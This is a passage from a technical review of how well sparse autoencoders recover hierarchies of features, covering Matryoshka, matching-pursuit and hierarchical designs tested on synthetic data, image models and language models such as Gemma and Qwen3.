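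The comparison favored matching pursuit in two ways. Costa and colleagues trained the other SAEs to use 1.36 active latents on average, the true number, but the matching-pursuit SAE could keep adding latents until the residual was almost zero, so it was under less of the sparsity pressure that causes absorption. The data also had as many dimensions as concepts, so the concepts' vectors didn't have to overlap as they do in language models.

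*SynthSAEBench* tests SAEs on 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed these activations best but were poor at recovering the true features. Reducing the number of dimensions, which increases the overlap between features, improved the reconstructions further but made the recovered features worse. Matching pursuit was apparently using accidental overlaps between vectors to reduce the reconstruction error. Its success on 20 concepts is therefore weak evidence that it would recover a hierarchy from a language model. Costa and colleagues say that their design may be a poor fit for data without a hierarchy.

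### A hierarchy in which every ordering agrees

On *SynthSAEBench*, Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly, but their latents matched the true features best. Their average F1 at detecting whether a feature was present was about 0.88, compared with 0.97 for probes trained on the true labels. They remained the best SAEs at this when *SynthSAEBench* changed the correlations between features, their frequencies, the variation in their strengths or the depth of the trees.

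This is good evidence that nesting helps recover features when the data contain a hierarchy and the SAE is too narrow for all of them. But it can't show whether the blocks sort features by generality or by error. The benchmark assigns features to the trees so that a child is never more frequent than its parent. Average strength also falls, from 5 for the first features to 4 for the last. Generality, frequency and strength therefore all favor the parent. The first block has 128 latents, which is also the number of trees.

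A more informative test would keep the trees but make some children strong enough to exceed the limit given above. If the score decides the order, those children should move ahead of their parents and absorb them. If they stayed behind, training would have to favor general features for some reason other than the score.

### Data with no hierarchy to find

All of these tests except the one on correlated pairs use data with a built-in hierarchy. Those tests can show that a Matryoshka SAE preserves a hierarchy, but not whether it would make data without one appear hierarchical. About a third of the features in *SynthSAEBench* belong to no tree, but the benchmark doesn't report results for them separately, and none of its variants removes all the trees.

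Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*. They generated data from 100 random vectors in 80 dimensions, with five active in each sample. Some vectors were much more common than others, but none was the parent of another. They trained Matryoshka SAEs with five blocks and an Ordered SAE, in which every latent is its own block. They matched latents to true vectors and measured how well the order of the latents agreed with the order of the vectors by frequency, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

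The Ordered SAE scored 0.73. Matryoshka SAEs scored 0.12 with fixed prefixes, with wide variation between runs, and 0.05 with random prefixes. An ordinary SAE scored 0.02. Coarse blocks don't explain the low Matryoshka scores, because five equal blocks in perfect order would score 0.96 even if the order inside each block were random. However, the Matryoshka latents had an average cosine of only about 0.5 with the vectors they were matched to, so many of them hadn't recovered a feature whose position could be checked. The result shows that training can fall well short of the order the loss favors.

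Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that a fully nested loss puts features in order of frequency. The theorem is false because it makes no assumption about the features' strengths. A counterexample has two features at right angles that never occur together. One is present in five of eight samples with strength 1, and the other is present in the remaining three with strength 3. Putting the more frequent feature first leaves a total squared error of 27 in the first prefix, while the opposite order leaves 5. In their experiment, all features had the same distribution of strengths, so frequency and the score gave the same order.

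The researchers did not look for parent-child pairs among these latents, so their experiment doesn't show whether nesting creates false ones. It probably wouldn't create many from independent features. Common features would come first, but a common latent would be active no more often than usual when a rarer one is active, which gives a lift of 1. Correlated features are more likely to produce false pairs. In Chanin and colleagues' positively correlated pair, the first feature has a lift of 1.6 when the second is present, and a narrow prefix would also make their vectors overlap. An early latent for the first feature and a later one for the second could then look like parent and child, although the second feature usually occurs without the first.

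The earlier example of gender and royalty suggests that when attributes cut across each other, a first block too small to represent them separately would learn a blend. There seems to be no published test of a Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with such attributes. The nearest substitute is a test on a chess-playing model, where researchers can check latents against the position on the board. A position combines squares, colors and types of piece, none of which is a kind of another. Bussmann and colleagues found no significant advantage for Matryoshka SAEs on this model. The Matryoshka SAEs matched the other designs with up to about 150 active latents and did slightly worse with more, possibly because the model's activations have only 512 dimensions.

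## Hierarchies found in dictionaries trained on real activations

Nobody knows the true features behind real activations, so researchers can't check directly whether a dictionary has put a parent before its child. They can instead check whether parents and children appear among the latents of an ordinary SAE, which isn't trained to find a hierarchy. They can also check whether the parents and children in a hierarchical dictionary are related in meaning, or only in the ways its design guarantees.

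### How general the early latents are

Bussmann and colleagues trained a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents on Gemma-2-2B and recorded how often each latent was active. On average, 32 latents were active on each token, and 22 of those were among the 2,304 in the first block. The average latent in the first block was therefore active on about 1 percent of tokens, compared with about 0.016 percent for the average latent in the last block.

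This fits the calculation in the previous section. However, latents that fire often do not necessarily have general meanings, and the researchers did not compare the meanings of early and late latents on Gemma.

The main benchmark tests on Gemma used latents from the whole dictionary. Each of 35 classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession or the language of a text, used the single latent that best predicted the answer. The Matryoshka SAEs did better than comparable SAEs without nesting at every level of sparsity. They also needed an average of one latent for each first letter, compared with three for the SAEs without nesting. Both results suggest that nesting keeps each broad concept in a single latent. Recording which block each chosen latent came from would show whether the broad concepts are also in the early blocks.

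The clearest example of a general latent with specific ones beside it comes from a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the corresponding female-words latent was no longer active on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had separate latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and still had one for female words in general. Matryoshka SAEs are designed to keep general latents alongside specific ones in this way, but this is one example from a very small model.

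### Seven requirements

Grandien and colleagues made the most systematic comparison, and they made it on images. They trained six kinds of SAE on CLIP, on DINOv2, an image model from Meta that learned without captions, and on Gemma 4, a Google language model that also accepts images. They required the following of a hierarchy:

- Interpretability: the images that activate a latent resemble one another.
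- Abstractness: the parent's images resemble one another less than the child's do.
- Sibling similarity: children of the same parent are active on similar images.
- Implication: the parent is active whenever the child is.
- Dominance: when both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong.
- Refinement: when the parent is active, at least one of its children usually is too.
- Correlation: the parent's strength rises with that of its strongest child.

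The first two depend on a measure called the monosemanticity score. If $a_i$ is a latent's strength on image $i$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $e_i$ is the vector that an image model assigns to that image, the score is

$$s_m = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j\,\cos(e_i,e_j)}{\sum_{i,j} a_i\,a_j}.$$

A latent's $s_m$ is the average similarity between pairs of images, with more weight on images that activate the latent strongly. A latent for owls should score higher than one for birds, because owls look more alike than birds in general do. The abstractness score is the share of parent-child links in which the child has the higher $s_m$, so chance is 0.5.

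The researchers checked the measure on ImageNet-1k, a labelled image collection with a known class hierarchy. The child class had the higher score in 94 percent of links. The measure therefore gives a high value for a real hierarchy, so a value near 0.5 is informative.

### Linking latents by co-activation

Only one of the six designs, the hierarchical SAE of Muchane and colleagues, comes with parent-child links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues inferred links from coverage, weighted by the child's strength. They linked parent $p$ to child $c$ if

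$$\frac{\sum_{x:\ p \text{ and } c \text{ active}} a_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\ c \text{ active}} a_c(x)} \ge 0.9.$$

For CLIP and DINOv2, they computed this on 500,000 web images and ignored latents active on fewer than 20 of them. They then removed small isolated groups and any latent whose children made up more than 5 percent of the dictionary, since such latents are often active almost everywhere and have no recognizable meaning. Finally, they deleted links that a longer chain already implied. For example, if "animal" links to "bird" and "bird" links to "owl", the graph has no separate link from "animal" to "owl".

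Coverage is a flawed test of whether one latent is the parent of another, but requiring at least 20 images rules out most chance matches. A parent that is active on a fifth of all images has a probability of about $3\times10^{-11}$ of being active on at least 18 of 20 unrelated ones, so we would expect no such match among roughly 19 million pairs of latents.

The threshold also determines the implication score in advance, so a high score is not a finding. It hides the worst absorption too, because if a child keeps its parent from firing on much more than a tenth of the child's activations, the pair is not linked and is left out of the scores.

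The abstractness score depends less on the threshold. A child's images are nearly a subset of the parent's, but a random subset would be about as varied as the whole, so the score rises well above 0.5 only if the children's images are more alike than the parent's.

### Hierarchy without hierarchical training

An ordinary SAE already contained a usable hierarchy. The table compares it with three hierarchical designs, each with about 6,140 latents. The nested-dictionary SAE, the Matryoshka design of Bussmann and colleagues, had prefixes of 96, 288, 672, 1,440, 2,976 and 6,144 latents.

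| Design | Share of latents in the graph (CLIP / DINOv2 / Gemma 4) | Latents on the third level or deeper (CLIP) | Children more specific than parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 35% / 14% / 14% | 80 | usually |
| nested dictionary | 16% / 7% / 10% | 2 | about as often as chance |
| nested sparsity | 54% / 32% / 47% | 1,147 | mainly between the top two levels |
| explicit hierarchy | 100% by design | 0 | almost never |

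On CLIP, the ordinary SAE's graph covered about a third of its latents, a much larger share than on the other two models, and scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. Nothing in the SAE's training rewarded a hierarchy, so it must come from the model's activations, the general pressure towards sparsity, or both. The latents' activations fit the hierarchy less well than their meanings did, because parents were often active without any of their children.

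The nested-dictionary SAE had fewer than half as many latents in its CLIP graph, and its children were hardly more specific than their parents. Grandien and colleagues suggest that nested dictionaries reduce absorption but mostly limit co-activation to rather abstract latents. The nested dictionary still grouped similar latents at least as well as the ordinary SAE did. The correlation between the similarity of two latents and the depth of their closest common ancestor was 0.22 for the nested dictionary and 0.19 for the ordinary SAE.

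The nested-sparsity SAE produced the deepest graph. Any of its latents can take part in any reconstruction, but each reconstruction uses a different number of the strongest ones, starting at 64 and doubling to 4,096, with a last one that uses all 6,144. The order of the latents therefore depends on the image. The dictionary has no blocks, which shows that a dictionary can contain a deep hierarchy without them.

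Some of that depth comes from near-duplicates. About 1,700 latents in the nested-sparsity SAE on CLIP had a sibling so similar that more than half of the images activating either one activated both. Overlap with the closest sibling averaged 0.07 on the first level and 0.49 on the second. Training this SAE with thousands of active latents does little to discourage duplicates, which may explain them. Below the second level, children were hardly more specific than their parents, although they were active together more often.

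The explicit hierarchy had the opposite problem to the ordinary SAE. Children were active only with their parents, as the design guarantees, but most children had no recognizable meaning. For example, one parent was active on kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. The abstractness score was close to zero because the parents' images were more alike than the children's.

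Another design, which penalizes separate groups of latents to different degrees, was no better than the ordinary SAE. The matching-pursuit SAE left the graph empty on CLIP, apparently because each latent removes its direction from what remains of the input, so latents with similar vectors seldom activate together. When the researchers instead linked its latents by the similarity of their activations, parents were active on only 12 percent of their children's images, and the child was the more specific latent in 3 percent of links.

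### Parents that fade as children grow

A short calculation shows how soft absorption, the weakening of a parent latent as its child latent grows stronger, can arise. Suppose that the child feature varies in strength, so that the activation is $a + z\,r$, where $a$ is the parent's vector, $r$ the refinement vector and $z$ the child's strength. If the child latent has the decoder vector $r + \delta a$ and the strength $z$, then

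$$a + z\,r = (1-\delta z)\,a + z\,(r+\delta a).$$

The parent latent's strength is $1-\delta z$, which falls as the child's strength $z$ increases. It reaches zero at $z = 1/\delta$, so hard absorption is the end point of soft absorption.

Grandien and colleagues found this pattern in every kind of SAE they could score. The correlation between parents and their strongest children was positive on average, but negative in many families in each design. In the ordinary SAE, children were also often stronger than their parents, but this can happen even in a perfect hierarchy. The negative correlations are better evidence of absorption, because in the equation above an SAE without absorption would keep the parent's strength constant.

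The Matryoshka designs did somewhat better, but the researchers suggest that a full solution may require relaxing the strict limits on active latents. This agrees with Peng and colleagues' experiment, where small SAEs recovered their missing parent latents when allowed more latents per text.

### Swimming pools and billiards

One family of latents in an SAE for CLIP had a parent for "pool", with children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. The billiards latent had two children of its own. Swimming pools and billiard tables don't look alike, and neither is a kind of the other. Grandien and colleagues attribute the family to the shared word in CLIP's training captions.

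The hierarchy may still be faithful to CLIP if CLIP places these images near each other, but it would be a hierarchy of word use rather than of things. The family resembles the earlier "crane" example, and it passes the activation test because the "pool" latent is active on both. DINOv2 never saw captions, so an SAE trained on it should have no such family. Checking this would be a simple test of the explanation.

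Other families had no such rationale. One parent was mostly active on birds in flight against the sky, but an automatic labelling method named it "asheville". Its children were active on the moon, plants and birds. In another family, several children were active on placeholder graphics.

### From images to text

Grandien and colleagues studied only images, so applying their results to SAEs for text is an inference. CLIP and DINOv2 give one vector for a whole picture, in which a tennis player, a racket and a court can appear together, whereas a text activation belongs to one token. The study also counts a tennis racket as a child of tennis, which is a looser relation than "is a kind of".

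In the Gemma 4 experiment, Grandien and colleagues gave a language model images without any text. They took activations from layer 26 of 35, at the 280 positions that represent patches of each image. The differences between the designs were similar to those on CLIP and DINOv2. This makes it less likely that the results depend on one image model, but it is little evidence of how the same layer represents text such as the word "owl".

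### Links learned during training

Luo and colleagues tested learned parent-child links on text. Their hierarchical SAE consists of four SAEs with 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 latents, each of which reconstructs the whole activation with about 50 active latents. Every 5,000 training steps, each latent gets a new parent, the latent in the next smaller SAE whose encoder vector is most similar to its own. The researchers trained with the loss that pulls a parent's contribution towards the sum of its children's, and also randomly replaced 5 percent of the parents' contributions with those of their children.

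The baseline was four SAEs of the same sizes, trained separately and linked afterwards by the same rule. The table shows how often the parent was active when the child was.

| Activations | Links learned in training | Links added afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 6 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B, layer 18 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

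Learning the links helped in every case, and it halved absorption in the largest dictionary for layer 13 of Gemma, from 0.156 to 0.078. But at least in Gemma, most of the agreement between levels was present without learned links. If latents were active independently, an average parent would be active on only 0.6 to 2.4 percent of its children's tokens, depending on the level. This figure would be higher if frequent parents attract more children, as they may, but probably not as high as 66 percent. Ordinary SAEs for text therefore also contain pairs of general and specific latents.

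The comparison is easier than finding a hierarchy inside one dictionary. The parent and child belong to different SAEs, so the parent's SAE gains nothing by turning the parent off when a latent in the next SAE is active. The linking rule also makes agreement more likely, because a latent's encoder vector determines when it is active, so latents with similar encoder vectors tend to be active together.

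In Qwen3-4B, even learned parents were inactive on about two thirds of their children's tokens, which doesn't fit the hierarchy that nested dictionaries assume. Luo and colleagues conclude that their method works across models, and it beats the baseline on each of them, but they leave open whether such mismatches come from the method or from activations that aren't hierarchical.

As a test of meaning, another language model, Qwen3-Max, read sample texts for both latents in each of 5,000 linked pairs and judged whether one concept was a more specific version of the other. It answered yes more often for learned links than for the baseline. The question did not specify which latent was the parent, so a pair would have passed even if the parent was the more specific concept.

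The published examples do run from general to specific. A latent for science and technology leads to one for scientific disciplines, which leads to separate latents for the word "science" and for names such as "biology" and "physics". A latent for time divides into one for days and one for longer periods.

Luo and colleagues also found that limiting each parent to two children slightly worsened the agreement between parents and children, which they take as a sign that concepts naturally have many branches. But each SAE is twice as large as the one above it and leaves 20 percent of its latents without a parent, so the average parent has 1.6 children whatever the model represents. The paper also reports that siblings are active on activations that lie close together in a two-dimensional plot. This would be expected from the linking rule, which makes latents siblings when their encoder vectors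 resemble the same parent's.

### Links fixed in advance

Muchane and colleagues fix which children belong to which parent before training, giving each parent its own small SAE with 16 or 64 children. The latents' meanings are learned during training. The researchers trained this design on a billion activations from multilingual Wikipedia articles and compared it with an ordinary SAE with the same number of top-level latents.

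The hierarchical SAE reconstructed the activations much better than the ordinary SAE, but this is weak evidence for hierarchy because it had many more latents. It could also have up to 64 active at once, compared with 32 for the ordinary SAE, because each active parent could add one active child. When Grandien and colleagues matched both numbers in their image experiments, the hierarchical SAE did worse. It left 11.5 percent of the variance in CLIP's activations unexplained, compared with 11.0 percent for the ordinary SAE, and 26.5 percent compared with 20.3 percent on DINOv2.

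Two other measurements are more direct evidence about the parents. Absorption in the first-letter test was lower than in the ordinary SAE. Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest latents at the end of each version. The English and French versions shared 3.8 of the eight on average, compared with 3.1 for the ordinary SAE. A latent that is active on the same content in several languages is more general than one active in only one language, so the parents seem somewhat more general.

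The evidence that children refine their parents consists of examples. A latent for marriage, which is also active on the Hindi and Serbian words for a wedding, has children for marriage, engagement and divorce. A latent for airports has a child for US airports, and one for question words has children for "what", "where" and "who". These groupings make sense, but not every child is a kind of its parent. Divorce is not a kind of marriage, and a latent for the Bay Area has a child for Stanford, which is a place within it.

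None of these measurements compares how specific parents and children are, so they don't contradict the near-zero abstractness that Grandien and colleagues found for the same design. The two studies also used very different settings, with 361 parents in the image version and about 16,000 in some of the text versions. Meaningful families may therefore be more common in text, but examples can't show how common they are.

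The loss function may also matter. When the researchers trained the design on Gemma's unembedding vectors, replacing ordinary squared error with another reconstruction objective made the latents far easier to interpret. Park and colleagues' right angles also depend on how distance is measured, so an SAE trained with ordinary squared error may be using the wrong coordinates to recover the hierarchy.

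### Training the same dictionary twice

A hierarchy found in the model should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, measured how consistently individual latents reappear. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity between paired decoder vectors. For TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest latents active on each token, the average was about 0.80 with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M. TopK was among the most consistent designs they compared. They had chosen the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so less careful training would probably give lower agreement.

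Frequent latents in the TopK SAEs were more stable:

| Activations per million tokens | Average cosine between runs |
|---|---|
| 0.1–2.4 | 0.51 |
| 2.4–54 | 0.74 |
| 54–1,200 | 0.84 |
| 1,200–26,700 | 0.89 |
| over 26,700 | 0.96 |

Parents are usually active more often than their children, so general latents should reappear across training runs more reliably than specific ones. Paired latents with a higher cosine also had more similar meanings. When a language model rated the similarity of their descriptions from 1 to 10, pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1. About a sixth of pairs had a cosine below 0.58, which suggests that these latents had no real counterpart in the other run.

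Song and colleagues found that a Matryoshka SAE was less consistent than the same kind of SAE without nesting. They did not study links between latents, but a link can recur only if both of its latents do, so links are probably less stable than latents.

Grandien and colleagues trained each SAE three times and report that the graphs were stable. The ordinary SAE's graph on CLIP had 2,120 latents, with a standard deviation of 42 between runs. This shows only that the graphs were similar in size, and they could still link entirely different concepts. Luo and colleagues report no repeated runs. To test whether the links are stable, one could match the latents of two runs, as Song and colleagues did, and count the links that appear in both.

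### Missing controls

The ImageNet check shows that the abstractness score detects a real hierarchy. These studies of trained dictionaries do not include the opposite check, on cases with no learned hierarchy.

As a control, researchers could train the same SAEs on artificial activations that have the same averages and correlations as the real ones but no further structure. Any families that still appeared would come from those correlations and the training objective, not from separate parent and child features.

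An untrained network provides another comparison. Its activations still depend on which tokens occur in the text, but it has learned nothing about owls and birds. If SAEs trained on its activations produced similar graphs, the hierarchy could not be credited to what the trained model had learned. This is a practical concern because Muchane and colleagues warn that automated interpretability scores can mislead, particularly for abstract latents, and they cite *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* by Heap and colleagues.

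Permuting the links would be the easiest control to run, since it needs no new training. For example, one could give each child in Luo and colleagues' trees the second most similar parent, or another parent that is active equally often, and repeat the scoring. *HiPACE* used a comparable substitution for WordNet families. If the language model rated the substitutes as related about as often as the assigned parents, the ratings would show only that nearby latents have related meanings.
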